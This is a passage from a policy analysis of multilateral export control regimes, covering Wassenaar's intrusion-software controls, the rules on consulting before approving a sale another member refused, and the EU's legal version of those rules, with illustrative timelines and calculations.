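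In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ... At Risk* (October 2014), security researchers Bratus, Capelis and colleagues warned of extensive harm to research and defensive software. They shared the aim of protecting dissidents and proposed different wording to achieve it.

The American proposal of May 2015 increased their concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US dual-use controls, proposed in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It read the technology entry as covering proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It also planned to refuse licences by default for any product with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses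 a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Under the proposal, officials could ask applicants for source code.

The Bureau expected to soften the proposed rule's effect by granting broad licences for certain users and destinations. It asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and they said it would. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies argued that the definition was too broad because it covered ordinary protective products that hook into a system to modify its code. The Bureau withdrew the proposal.

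Meanwhile, the EU added intrusion software to its control list in 2015, using the same text. The British reading, as King presented it in 2017, covered commercial spyware kits for police forces and commercial software for testing a network's defences. It did not cover samples of malicious code, open-source testing tools or bug bounty reports, in which researchers privately tell a company about a flaw in return for a reward. The American proposal also covered commercial testing software, but it could have required a licence for a privately reported flaw. A researcher in London could therefore have emailed a report abroad without a licence, while a colleague in Boston might have needed one to send the same report, even though both governments had agreed to the same text.

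This comparison suggests that much of the problem lay in the American reading, since Britain applied the text without treating bug reports as exports of weapons-related know-how. But the companies' concern about the text also had merit, because a narrow official reading protects researchers only until officials change it, which they can do without consulting anyone. Anderson cautioned in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* that interpretations might vary among states.

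The split could also make it harder to match an application to an earlier refusal. The Bureau noted that the United States already controlled many of these products as encryption items. If a European government had refused to license a spyware kit and reported the refusal under 4.D.4, an American officer whose application for the same kit was filed under an encryption entry would have missed the connection when searching by item number. The mismatch lasted for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) still describe the American entry for internet surveillance systems as new, although members had agreed on the entry in 2013.

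### Changing the text instead of settling the case

After withdrawing its proposal, the United States could not ask anyone to rule on whether the British or the American reading was correct, so it could only try to change the text. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek the removal of the intrusion software controls. That December, according to Hinck, American negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language, even though they had brought technical experts from the security industry. The consensus rule lets any member block a new entry, and it also makes existing entries hard to remove.

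In December 2017, the members agreed on a redraft that exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, as well as software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner or administrator. Hinck also dates the phrase "command and control" to this meeting, but King's slides from July 2017 already contain it alongside the older wording, so members probably agreed on that wording in 2016.

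Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, told CyberScoop that people doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. Hinck was more cautious because the exemptions left unclear whether the definition still covered legitimate tools used for other purposes. Members also added a note preserving national authorities' right to check that exporters comply, so each government still decides whether a particular exchange counts as vulnerability disclosure.

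Members have had more success where they could replace a judgement with a measurement. Until 2014, Wassenaar's drone entry covered aircraft that could navigate by themselves or fly under remote control beyond the pilot's sight, with an exception for model aircraft. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2017 slides, a French official noted that this did not clearly separate commercial drones from dangerous ones. The revised entry covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour.

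Technical notes in the control list define its terms. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2022 notes, for example, require exporters to calculate a drone's endurance at sea level, in standard atmospheric conditions and without wind, so two officials with the same data sheet should reach the same answer. No such test exists for software "specially designed" to control intrusion software, because the answer depends partly on what its designer intended.

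Manufacturers can design products to fall just short of the measurements in control lists, and members have to keep updating the numbers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the missile regime also have handbooks that help officials match items to list entries. When Evans wrote in 2014, only the missile regime's handbook was public. He suggested that governments might value some ambiguity, because a precise public description could help a weapons programme.

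In Wassenaar, an Expert Group does most of the drafting. It usually holds two formal sessions a year, each about two weeks long. Large delegations, such as those of the United States, Britain and Russia, have ten or more people, while some small members rarely send anyone. Licensing and customs officers have a separate meeting to compare how they apply the rules. The Expert Group tries to resolve political objections before its proposals reach the annual plenary in December.

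A change proposed in spring therefore can't become agreed text before December, and each government must then add it to its own regulations. An officer deciding on an application this month can't wait for that, and has to rely on their own government's interpretation or ask the government that refused the earlier one.

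## Consulting before approval, and approving anyway

Once an officer has matched a new application to another member's refusal, the officer's government should consult the government that refused or, in Wassenaar, report any approval afterwards. In all four regimes, the officer's government can approve the sale even if the other government still objects.

The table sets out the published rules, with COCOM's veto for comparison.

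| Arrangement | Contact before or after approval? | Who must hear of it? | Deadline | Must anyone give reasons? | Can another member block the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | Before | The other members | The sale waited for their review | Unclear | Yes, any member |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use items | Before | The member that refused | No published time limit | No published duty | No |
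| Australia Group | Before | The member that refused | No published time limit | No published duty | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Before | The member that refused | No published time limit | No published duty | No |
| Wassenaar, Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | After | All other members | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 | No | No |
| Wassenaar, other dual-use items | Neither | Nobody | None | No | No |

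### What the rules ask for

The Australia Group has the clearest wording. A member will grant a licence for an export essentially identical to one that another member has refused "only ... after consultations" with that member, although the decision remains the government's "sole and sovereign judgment". This rule is in a part of the guidelines that applies only to participants, so a country that follows the guidelines without joining the group accepts the criteria for judging exports but not the duty to consult.

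The website of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes a "no-undercut" policy under which members consult each other before considering the export of a listed item that another member has refused. This wording mentions only the item, so it could cover a sale to a different buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs* describe a narrower and more practical version, in which members consult before approving the same or similar items for the same end-user. The MTCR's guidelines also do not distinguish between exports to members and non-members, whereas Wassenaar members notify one another only about sales to non-members.

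The regimes' own texts require a member only to consult before approving a sale that another member has denied. People sometimes mistake this for a promise to refuse. Fergusson (2003), in *The Export Administration Act*, a report for the US Congress, described a no-undercut provision as meaning that a member will not license such a sale.

The published rules also set no minimum length for a consultation and don't provide for a refusing government that never answers. A government that wants the sale could treat one phone call as enough, or the refusing government could keep promising a fuller reply until the buyer loses patience. The rules don't require the second government to report its decision either. GAO pointed out that members of the three regimes with a consultation rule do not share their approvals, which makes it difficult to tell whether they are following the no-undercut policy.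 The missile regime has no compliance provisions, and its members settle questions bilaterally.

Wassenaar's rule is stronger in one respect, because its undercut notice goes to every member. 41 governments should therefore learn that a buyer refused by one of them has found another supplier. The other regimes require consultation only with the refusing government, so the remaining members may never hear about the sale.

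### The nuclear suppliers' unpublished memorandum

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's public documents describe the duty to consult in two ways. Its dual-use guidelines say only that suppliers should exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate". Under that wording, the government considering the new order could decide that no consultation was necessary. The group's description of itself, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, is firmer. It records a 1992 decision to set up procedures ensuring that members do not approve dual-use transfers "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification".

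The firmer duty probably comes from the Memorandum of Understanding that members adopted at the same 1992 meeting. Neither document reproduces the memorandum, and it does not seem to be public. The firmer version is probably right, since GAO reviewed internal regime documents and also found a formal no-undercut policy in the group. But outsiders cannot check whether the memorandum sets a time limit for replies, allows exceptions or defines what counts as a matching application.

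This also matters to governments outside the group. The suppliers invite every state to adhere to their guidelines, but a state that accepts can read only the weaker sentence.

### When refusals count against a whole country

Refusals to export dual-use items can also affect sales of nuclear plants. Under the sixth paragraph of the group's Part 1 guidelines, which cover items made specially for nuclear use, suppliers should be especially restrained in sensitive transfers to a state when more than one member has an active dual-use denial notification against entities there. The group's chairman sent the amended text containing this clause to the IAEA in July 2011. The IAEA reproduced that text in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), and the clause remains in its *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016).

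If member A has refused to sell a vacuum furnace to one company in country X, and member B has refused to sell a machine tool to another, member C should be especially careful about supplying X's national nuclear agency with equipment for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. This holds even if no member has ever refused the agency anything, because the two refusals suggest that someone in X is seeking equipment for a weapons programme. If A had sent both notifications, the clause would not apply, because it requires refusals by more than one government. It is less clear whether the clause applies when A and B have refused different companies, as here, since the wording could also mean that two governments must have refused the same company.

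Requiring a second government's refusal is a sensible protection against one government's mistake or grudge, but the two refusals may not be independent. Suppliers should weigh earlier refusals among other factors, so B may have turned its applicant down partly because of what A had reported about procurement in X, in which case both notifications could rest on a single piece of intelligence.

The clause recommends restraint but does not ban transfers. The same paragraph is stricter about plants and technology for reprocessing or enriching uranium. Suppliers should not authorise these transfers unless the recipient meets six criteria, such as full compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before the transfers begin, the supplier should also consult the other members about the conditions attached to them, even if no member has refused a similar sale.

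Under the Part 1 guidelines, suppliers should consult promptly if one of them believes that a recipient has violated its undertakings, for example by exploding a nuclear device. Pending an early conclusion, none of them should act in a way that could prejudice measures the others may take. The published dual-use guidelines have no equivalent standstill for an ordinary licence.

### One application, day by day

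The next example follows one order for underwater sensors under each rule. Country A refuses to license the shipment, and the buyer then tries country B. The time limits are Wassenaar's, but the dates are invented. A takes 30 days to report its refusal in both versions, so only the consultation rule differs.

| Day | If B must consult first | If B only has to give notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
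| 0 | A refuses the licence | A refuses the licence |
| 30 | A notifies the other members | A notifies the other members |
| 35 | The buyer applies in B | The buyer applies in B |
| 40 | B finds the match and asks A for its reasons | B finds the match and continues its own assessment |
| 45 | B waits for A's answer | B approves the sale |
| 55 | A replies that the buyer shares an address with a naval workshop | The manufacturer prepares the shipment |
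| 60 | B decides, knowing about the workshop | The sensors leave B |
| 75 | If B has approved, the sensors leave | B should preferably have sent its notice by now |
| 105 | | Last day for B's notice |

Under prior consultation, A can still prevent the sale by persuading B. B could also approve fewer sensors, or ask the buyer for proof of where it will install them. The exchange can also help the buyer. If A had confused the buyer with another company, B's question might lead A to discover the mistake and withdraw its refusal.

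Under the notice rule, A learns of the sale between 15 and 45 days after the sensors have shipped. It can no longer prevent that shipment, but it can ask B to stop later deliveries, spare parts and training. Other members can examine the buyer's next order more closely. A may also decide it is pointless to keep holding back its own manufacturer, in which case the notice has weakened the original refusal.

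Notice after approval is more useful when the goods take longer to deliver. If the manufacturer needed six months to build the sensors, they would leave B around day 225. A notice sent between day 75 and day 105 would then give A at least 120 days to persuade B to revoke the licence, if B's law allowed that. Such notice is least useful for goods already in stock, and nearly useless for software or technical data that an exporter can send the same afternoon.

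Neither rule helps much if the refusal is reported late. Suppose the buyer had applied in B on day 5 and B had approved the sale on day 25, before A reported its refusal. B would have had no reason to consult. Read literally, Wassenaar's rule would still apply, because it covers any approval of a transaction that another member has denied in the past three years, whether or not the approving government knew of the denial. B should send a notice by day 85, but it would realise this only if someone checked incoming refusals against licences already granted, as well as new applications against old refusals.

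A government can always consult voluntarily. John Holum, a senior State Department adviser, testified in April 2000 that Wassenaar encouraged consultation in such cases (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, 2000). He also thought the greatest successes with dual-use goods had come from bilateral contacts. The State Department chaired four committees that sifted intelligence for worrying sales, and American diplomats then approached the supplier's government. This too is consultation before a sale, but it depends on American intelligence discovering the sale in time. A prior consultation rule would require the supplier's government to raise the matter itself.

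### Why Wassenaar's founders did not want it

Most of the recorded objections from the 1990s concern COCOM's veto. Holum told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that some members had resented the veto even during the Cold War, and that afterwards America's partners would no longer follow COCOM's procedures. He said some of them would have been content to return to purely national decisions, but the United States pressed for a new arrangement. Fred Thompson, the committee's chairman, was sceptical. He said he had always read that the United States had led the effort to abolish COCOM, and he recalled President Clinton campaigning for looser controls.

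William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, explained the partners' reasons to the committee in more detail. The military threat to Europe that had justified a veto was gone. European governments had no intention of adopting American sanctions against Iran, Cuba, India or Pakistan, and they believed Washington would use a veto to enforce them. There was also a lot of legitimate trade in the items on Wassenaar's lists, so the blanket refusals that worked for weapons of mass destruction would not work for these items.

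Members also disagreed about which buyers were dangerous. Holum named Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but not China, as countries that members broadly regarded as a serious concern. Reinsch said that the United States had approved only two five-axis machine tools for China in recent years, while its Wassenaar partners had approved more than 20. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had told Washington that they would sell China chipmaking equipment even if the United States would not.

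None of this fully explains why Wassenaar's founders also rejected prior consultation, which leaves the final decision with the seller. Many of the same governments had accepted it as nuclear suppliers in 1992. One reason is probably that consultation is a heavier burden when there are many ordinary sales and little agreement about the buyers. If Germany had to consult the United States before selling China any machine tool that the United States had refused to sell it, German exporters would wait months while their government heard objections it had already decided to reject.

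The consensus rule also favoured a weak text. The founders' first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because they could not agree on every issue, and by then they needed Russia's consent too. Thompson said at the 2000 hearing that he understood Russia was among the members most reluctant to accept prior notification or a rule against undercutting.

### American attempts to change the rule

The United States kept trying to strengthen Wassenaar after 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Members Remain Divided on Arrangement's Scope* reports that most members wanted a stronger arrangement at the December 1999 plenary, but a few frustrated their efforts, with Russia the most resistant. Members did widen their reporting of arms transfers beyond the categories of the United Nations' arms register, which the British government welcomed in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

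A year later the United States proposed ten more categories of weapons for members to report. The Arms Control Association's *Little Progress at Wassenaar Export Control Regime Plenary* reports that France and Russia blocked the plan. France argued that members should first make the existing procedures work. France had a point, because an American official complained at the same meeting that a few countries consistently failed to take part in the exchange on dual-use goods. In a report that the Acronym Institute published, a study group urged President George W. Bush to seek reform step by step.

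By 2002 the United States was asking directly for a no-undercut policy. The trade newsletter WTTL (2002) reported Washington's argument that the other regimes already had one, and said the issue would probably come up again at the December plenary. Kenneth Juster, the American under secretary in charge of dual-use controls, said agreement was difficult because European governments felt that Wassenaar had made more progress on dual-use goods than on arms. They found it hard to go to their parliaments with another dual-use measure unless the arms side advanced too, but Russia was refusing an American proposal to report transfers of small arms.

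That obstacle shrank in December 2003, when members added small arms and light weapons to the past transfers they report, but they still did not agree to discuss future sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement's secretariat lists every amendment to the founding text between 1996 and 2014, and none changes the paragraph on undercuts. The imbalance between arms and dual-use goods therefore explains at most part of the resistance.

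Nothing in the text stops members from consulting before a sale, but a government that expects an objection has little reason to do so. Fergusson reported that some critics think notice after a sale prevents effective consultation before it, which slightly overstates the problem.

### National discretion or a duty to refuse

A stricter regime could make one member's refusal binding on the others. The usual defence of national discretion is that governments have different information. Holum described a "constant struggle" within the US government over how much intelligence to share with partners, because disclosure could expose its sources. If member A's refusal bound member B, B would have to turn away one of its own industry's customers on evidence that A would not show it.

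Supporters of a duty can reply that consultation fails in precisely this case. If A's best evidence is too secret to share, A cannot persuade B, and the intelligence stops only A's own exporters. This is true, but A could also claim secrecy to hide a weak case or a commercial motive, and B has no way to tell the difference. Making A's refusal binding on B would therefore require much more trust than Wassenaar's members have in one another.

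Reinsch counted it a success that Wassenaar included Russia, Ukraine and other former Warsaw Pact countries, as well as newer industrial powers such as South Korea and Argentina. Holum thought it better to have Russia inside because it had much of the technology in question, even though its presence made consensus harder. Few of these states would have joined an arrangement that let Washington stop their exports.

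Thompson doubted that a large membership was worth much without obligations. He said some people might consider Wassenaar little more than a discussion society. He suggested that it could do harm by giving its members an "umbrella of approval", since a government that saw others selling to a difficult country might be more willing to sell there itself. Holum answered that national controls would be less rigorous without Wassenaar, but neither man had figures to settle the question.

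The membership argument is good against a veto but much weaker against prior consultation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is larger than Wassenaar and includes China and Russia, but still expects its members to consult.

The United States also had its own reasons to avoid a veto. Reinsch warned that other Wassenaar members would probably veto some American transfers to allies and security partners. He was not sure that Americans would want Russia to "sit in judgment" on their exports to parts of Asia and the Middle East. The other members doubted that the United States would respect a veto when its own interests were at stake.

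Governments also have reason to keep the decision because they are legally accountable for it. An official who refuses a licence has to justify the refusal under national law, and the exporter may appeal. Another government's objection is a weak justification if the law requires evidence about the sale itself. Nuclear suppliers add in their 2026 self-description that the Non-Proliferation Treaty places its export duties on "each State Party", so each government must exercise proper control itself. But a parliament could change national law to make another member's refusal a valid ground for refusing a licence. The need for legislation is a practical obstacle to a binding rule, not a reason to think the rule would be wrong.

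The strongest reason for a duty is that one country's refusal may achieve nothing on its own. Senator Joseph Lieberman told the hearing that if allies sold what American companies could not, the ban might fail to stop an adversary and also damage the industries that America's own defence depended on. According to Fergusson, US machine tool makers similarly complained that strict American controls on China, with few constraints on anyone else, hurt only American companies. But looser American controls would have solved the manufacturers' problem just as well.

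This calculation compares the dangerous sales a binding rule would prevent with the legitimate sales it would block. As in the earlier examples, a supplier mistakenly approves a dangerous sale with probability 0.1, or 0.01 once another member has warned it. Suppose each supplier also wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate buyers, and a supplier that has seen such a refusal repeats it half the time. Of 10,000 buyers, 20 are dangerous, and every buyer keeps asking until a supplier approves the sale or all have refused.

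| | Warnings only, 10 suppliers | Warnings only, 42 suppliers | First refusal binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous buyers who succeed, out of 20 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 2 |
| Legitimate buyers who find no supplier, out of 9,980 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | About 200 |

With ten suppliers, the binding rule stops between one and two additional dangerous buyers and shuts out about 200 legitimate ones, or roughly 130 for each additional dangerous buyer stopped. With 42 suppliers, that number falls to about 33. Judging by these invented figures, a duty to refuse seems to make most sense when an item has many possible suppliers and a single mistake would be disastrous. Governments might well accept shutting out legitimate buyers of centrifuge parts, but they are much less likely to accept it for thermal cameras or ordinary machine tools, which make up more of Wassenaar's business.

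Members can also limit discretion by agreeing in advance how to decide applications for certain items. The missile regime does this for its most dangerous items, such as complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its members apply a strong presumption of denial to these items whatever the stated purpose, and they completely ban exports of the factories that make them. No member has to trust another's intelligence about a particular buyer, because the decision depends mainly on the item. The method suits items with few harmless uses. For the dual-use components on the rest of the list, members still judge each sale separately, and the duty to consult connects their decisions.

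## How the European Union made consultation a legal duty

In the four regimes, consulting before an undercut is at most a political commitment. For the 27 member states of the European Union (EU) it is also a legal duty, under one set of rules for dual-use goods and another for arms.

The European Union's dual-use rules are in Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, as Michel, Caponetti and colleagues (2020) explain in *The European Union Dual-Use Items Control Regime*, so licensing officers have to follow it even without a national law on the subject. The Dual-Use Regulation's control list draws on those of the four regimes, and the EU has recently added some items of its own. Each government still decides its own exporters' licence applications.

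### From one refusal to the next application

Article 16 of the regulation sets out the procedure:

1. A government that refuses a licence notifies the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. It does the same if it annuls, suspends, revokes or substantially limits a licence it has already granted.
2. Before deciding a new application, a government checks all valid denials for an essentially identical transaction.
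3. If it finds one, it consults the government that issued the denial.
4. That government has 10 working days to say whether it considers the two transactions essentially identical. If they need more information, the governments can agree on an extension of up to 30 working days. Silence counts as an answer that the transactions do not match.
5. If the second government then grants the licence, it notifies all the other member states and the Commission and explains its decision.

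The deadline fills a gap in the regimes' published rules, but a failure to reply favours the exporter. If the refusing government misses the deadline because its office is short of staff or its intelligence service needs a month to clear a document, the second government can treat the sale as a new one. Article 16 requires the refusing government to say only whether the transactions match. It does not have to defend its refusal at this stage, although it should have shared the relevant information when it first reported the denial.

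The duty to notify also applies when a government "has determined that the intended export is not to be authorised". This could cover some of the informal refusals that GAO found governments were not reporting, but not cases where a company never applies. In 2024, member states were still discussing how to interpret the provision, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

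An EU government that issues a denial must review it within three years and revoke, amend or renew it. For Wassenaar's undercut notice, by contrast, a denial lapses after three years. At the third EU review, about nine years after the refusal, the government must give reasons if it wants to keep the denial in force.

The procedure also covers refusals under catch-all controls, which the Australia Group's no-undercut policy leaves out, and it binds member states that are outside some of the regimes. Brockmann and Héau report, for example, that at the end of 2023 Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia had not joined the missile regime and had only declared that they follow its guidelines. EU law still requires them to consult over missile parts, as it does other member states.

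### A definition and a narrow veto

Under the regulation, two transactions match if the items have "essentially identical parameters or technical characteristics" and either the end-user or the consignee is the same. In the earlier example of the fermenter refused to Orrin Biologics, a sale through a distributor would match because Orrin is still the end-user. A sale to Orrin's sister company would still not match. The 90-litre model is less clearly covered than under the Australia Group's rule, since "essentially identical" is probably stricter than "same or similar".

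Under Article 16, the second government can approve the sale even if the first one objects. Article 14 is stricter when a company applies for an individual licence in one member state but the goods are in another. The first state must consult the second, whose objection is binding if made within 10 working days. Germany can therefore block a Belgian company from exporting machine tools from a German warehouse. The rule does not apply to most exports to a short list of friendly countries, such as Japan and the United States.

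EU governments let another member state veto an export only when the goods are on that state's territory. If the goods are elsewhere, a member state that believes a sale would harm its essential security interests can only ask the other government to refuse or revoke the licence. That government must begin consultations at once and finish them within 10 working days, but it can still allow the sale.

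### The parallel rule for arms

Member states first agreed on a no-undercut principle for arms in a political code of conduct in 1998. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member governments meet, replaced the code with *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008). A common position binds the member governments but does not apply directly to companies.

The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) sets out the practical details for licensing officials.

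| | Dual-use goods | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Which denials count | All that are still valid | Those of the past three years |
| What officials compare | Technical characteristics, and end-user or consignee | Mainly specifications, quantities, customers and end-users |
| Time to reply | 10 working days, with an extension of up to 30 | Three weeks, or longer if the consulted state says it needs more time |
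| Meaning of silence | The transactions do not match | No objection to the sale |
| Who receives an explanation of an approval | All member states and the Commission | The state that refused; the others hear only the decision, within a month |
| Who decides | The government with the new application | The government with the new application |

The arms test is easier to avoid because it considers quantity. If one country refuses an order for 5,000 rifles, another could argue that an order for 500 from the same ministry is a different transaction. The definition for dual-use goods does not include quantity.

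A second government that refuses the same arms sale should issue its own denial notification. A third government then has two governments to consult, and a new three-year period starts from the later refusal. But the second refusal may be based only on the first, as can also happen under the nuclear suppliers' clause on denials by more than one government.

The guide also makes an exception for member states whose policies are stricter than the common rules require. If a state refuses a licence only because of its stricter policy, it still reports the denial, but other governments need not consult it before approving the same sale or give it a detailed explanation afterwards. This is reasonable, since one country's stricter policy would otherwise create work for 26 other licensing offices. As with Wassenaar's reporting rule, though, whether the exception applies depends largely on how the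 refusing government describes its reasons.

In April 2025 the Council of the European Union revised the common position through *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779*. The decision rewrote the criteria for judging exports, for example by adding the risk that a buyer will use the arms for serious acts of gender-based violence. It left the article on consultation unchanged, but a new paragraph encourages states that develop weapons together to consult each other about export risks. The next review is due by April 2030.

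### What the annual figures count

According to the European Commission, member states reported 487 denials of dual-use exports in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, and authorised trade worth €77.6 billion. There was about one denial for every 38 individual licences, although some of the denials may concern other kinds of licence. For surveillance technology, which the Commission counts separately, governments received 320 export applications, granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 20 refusals the year before.

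These total 500 denials. If governments kept refusing at that rate and each denial stayed valid for three years, an officer would have about 1,500 records to search. An electronic system can handle that many, and the EU has one, the Dual-Use e-System.

The Commission's figures on denials do not include the number of consultations. For arms, the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) counts consultations by destination and by the state that began or received them, and lists denials by destination and by category of weapon. The counts do not show how many of the sales under consultation went ahead.

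The number of denials is also a poor measure of how strict a government is. According to the arms report, defence companies usually know their government's policy and don't apply for licences they expect it to refuse. Dual-use denials fell between 2023 and 2024, which could mean that officials became more lenient, that buyers gave less cause for suspicion, or that exporters became better at predicting refusals. The total would count a buyer twice if two member states refused it, and it doesn't show whether a refused buyer later found a supplier in Asia.

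Some of this secrecy is deliberate. According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, publishing licensing data could allow suppliers outside the EU to undercut member states' refusals. That concern is reasonable for buyers' names, but much weaker for a yearly total of licences granted after another state's denial, which would not identify any customer. That total would also be the best available measure of whether the rule works.

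The European Union's duty to consult on arms exports was political from 1998 and became legally binding in 2008, with the decision left to each government throughout. If the law made governments more careful, a smaller share of consultations should have ended in approval after 2008. This can't be checked without figures on outcomes, and there is no good public evidence that the law led governments to refuse more sales.

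### The split over arms for Saudi Arabia

In October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Germany then stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia, including deliveries it had already licensed. France and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, did not follow. Critics often cite this split as proof that Europe's common rules don't work.

Whether France or Britain undercut Germany, as the rule defines it, depends on individual sales. An undercut occurs only if Germany denied a particular order and another member state then approved an essentially identical one within three years. A general halt to exports is not a denial of a particular order. If Germany stopped delivering patrol boats and France sold howitzers, the two transactions were not essentially identical, even though the customer was the same. It is less clear whether suspending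 deliveries counts as a denial. The dual-use rules require a government to report a suspended licence, but the common position defines a denial as a refusal to authorise a sale, and the 2025 guide adds only revoked licences to that definition.

France or Britain may have approved an order that Germany had formally refused. If so, they had to consult Germany first and explain their reasons afterwards, but they could have done both and still made the sale. Consultations are confidential, so outsiders can't check. On the public record, this was a difference of policy towards a country, which the common position expressly permits. Member states are supposed to assess buyers jointly where appropriate, but they don't have to reach the same conclusion.

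In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London found that British ministers had not properly assessed whether past Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The court applied a criterion about the buyer's conduct that also appears in the EU's common position. The ruling led Britain to stop granting new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, until it redid the assessment and resumed about a year later. The duty to consult Germany played no part in the pause.

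Germany influenced its partners mainly through the parts it supplied. The Eurofighter jets that Britain sold to Saudi Arabia contained German parts, so Germany could obstruct a British export by withholding them. This is almost the reverse of an undercut, because the refusing state could stop another state's sale. Britain and France complained that withholding parts made Germany an unreliable partner.

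France and Germany responded in October 2019 with an agreement on joint projects. Each government would normally let the other export weapons they had developed together, unless a sale threatened its own direct interests or national security. For many other products, each would promptly license components worth less than 20% of the finished system. The agreement made sales more predictable by limiting each government's power to refuse them, whereas a no-undercut rule is meant to make a refusal more effective.

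The Council of the European Union's 2025 guide offers all member states similar options for joint projects. Member states can limit objections to exceptional cases, such as a risk that someone will use the weapon against a member state's forces. A country that supplies components can also let the country that assembles the weapon judge the export on its behalf. These options are voluntary, and a government can still revoke a licence if conditions in the buyer's country get worse.

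### What the regimes would need to copy it

A shared database is the easiest part to reproduce. Nuclear suppliers and Wassenaar members already have electronic systems, and the EU has opened part of its procedure to outsiders. Because the Dual-Use Regulation still applies to exports from Northern Ireland after Brexit, the European Commission built a secure tool that lets British officials see denials of essentially identical transactions and consult the governments that issued them. The EU has also exchanged information on arms with Norway through a separate system since 2012.

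No regime has a court, and its members are unlikely to accept one, but a court might add less than it seems. The Commission can sue a member state in the EU's Court of Justice for breaking a regulation, for example by failing to consult. It would have few grounds to sue if the government consulted properly and then approved the sale, because Article 16 allows that. Breaches are also hard to discover when the notifications are confidential. Arms exports fall under foreign and security policy, over which the Court has only limited powers. One of the tasks for 2025 in the Council of the European Union's annual report is to assess what *Neves*, a recent judgment on sanctions, might mean for arms export controls.

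Much of the procedure doesn't need a court. The three-week deadline for arms, for example, is in a guide that has no legal force of its own. Wassenaar's members could adopt a similar deadline and a similar rule on silence as political commitments if they all agreed.

The common market is harder to replace. Most dual-use goods move between member states without a licence, and an export licence from one state is valid throughout the EU's customs territory. Goods licensed by a lax government can therefore leave through another country's port, which gives every government a reason to want a say in the others' licensing decisions. Wassenaar's members have no common customs territory, so Japan has less reason to give Argentina a say over its exports.

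EU governments also bargain constantly with one another over budgets, farming and other matters, so one that ignored its partners' denials might get worse terms in another negotiation. They share sanctions and arms embargoes, which settle some of the hardest cases before anyone applies for a licence. A French official can explain a refusal to a Dutch colleague without informing Russia, which would receive any notification sent to all Wassenaar members. Making consultation a legal duty in Wassenaar would not make governments more willing to share their evidence.

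## Sales that went ahead over other members' objections

A government that approves a sale over another member's objection does not necessarily break a rule. SIPRI quotes the central passage of the nuclear suppliers' unpublished 1992 memorandum, under which a member that consults and then approves a sale another has refused should also notify all the others. The restriction on that sale then lapses.

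Every nuclear supplier should therefore hear of an undercut, though the group's public texts do not mention undercuts. After that, any of them can approve the same sale without consulting anyone. This is fair to suppliers that held back while a competitor sold. But it also means that after a single undercut, a buyer who wants 40 vacuum furnaces and has found a seller for only one could seek the rest from every supplier in the group.

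The table shows which approvals break a regime's rules. A breach here means a broken political promise.

| What the approving government does | Regimes that expect consultation | Wassenaar, for items on the two sensitive lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consults the refusing government, then approves | Allowed | Allowed, if it reports the approval |
| Approves without consulting | Breach | Allowed, if it reports the approval |
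| Approves and tells nobody | Breach | Breach |
| Argues that the rule does not cover the sale | Depends on the argument | Depends on the argument |

Outsiders can rarely identify an approval made without consultation, because they would need to know that one member confidentially refused a sale, that another confidentially approved it, and that the two did not consult. The best-known disputes are about whether a rule covers the sale at all. Russia and China each supplied nuclear items to a country that did not meet the group's conditions, and each argued that an exception applied. Other members objected before the sales were complete, but the sellers went ahead. Neither sale was an undercut, because neither dispute was about a denial notification.

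### Russian fuel for Tarapur

The power station at Tarapur in western India has two American-built reactors. The United States supplied their fuel until 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. China, not yet a member of the suppliers' group, later provided fuel but stopped after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Russia, which was a member, agreed on 16 August 2000 to supply more.

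The group agreed in 1992 that suppliers should send reactors and fuel to a country only if it accepts IAEA inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are exempt, but India is not one of them. It admitted inspectors to Tarapur but not to all its other sites. The 2016 version of the guidelines allows an exception when a transfer is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and inspectors cover those facilities. The supplier should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them.

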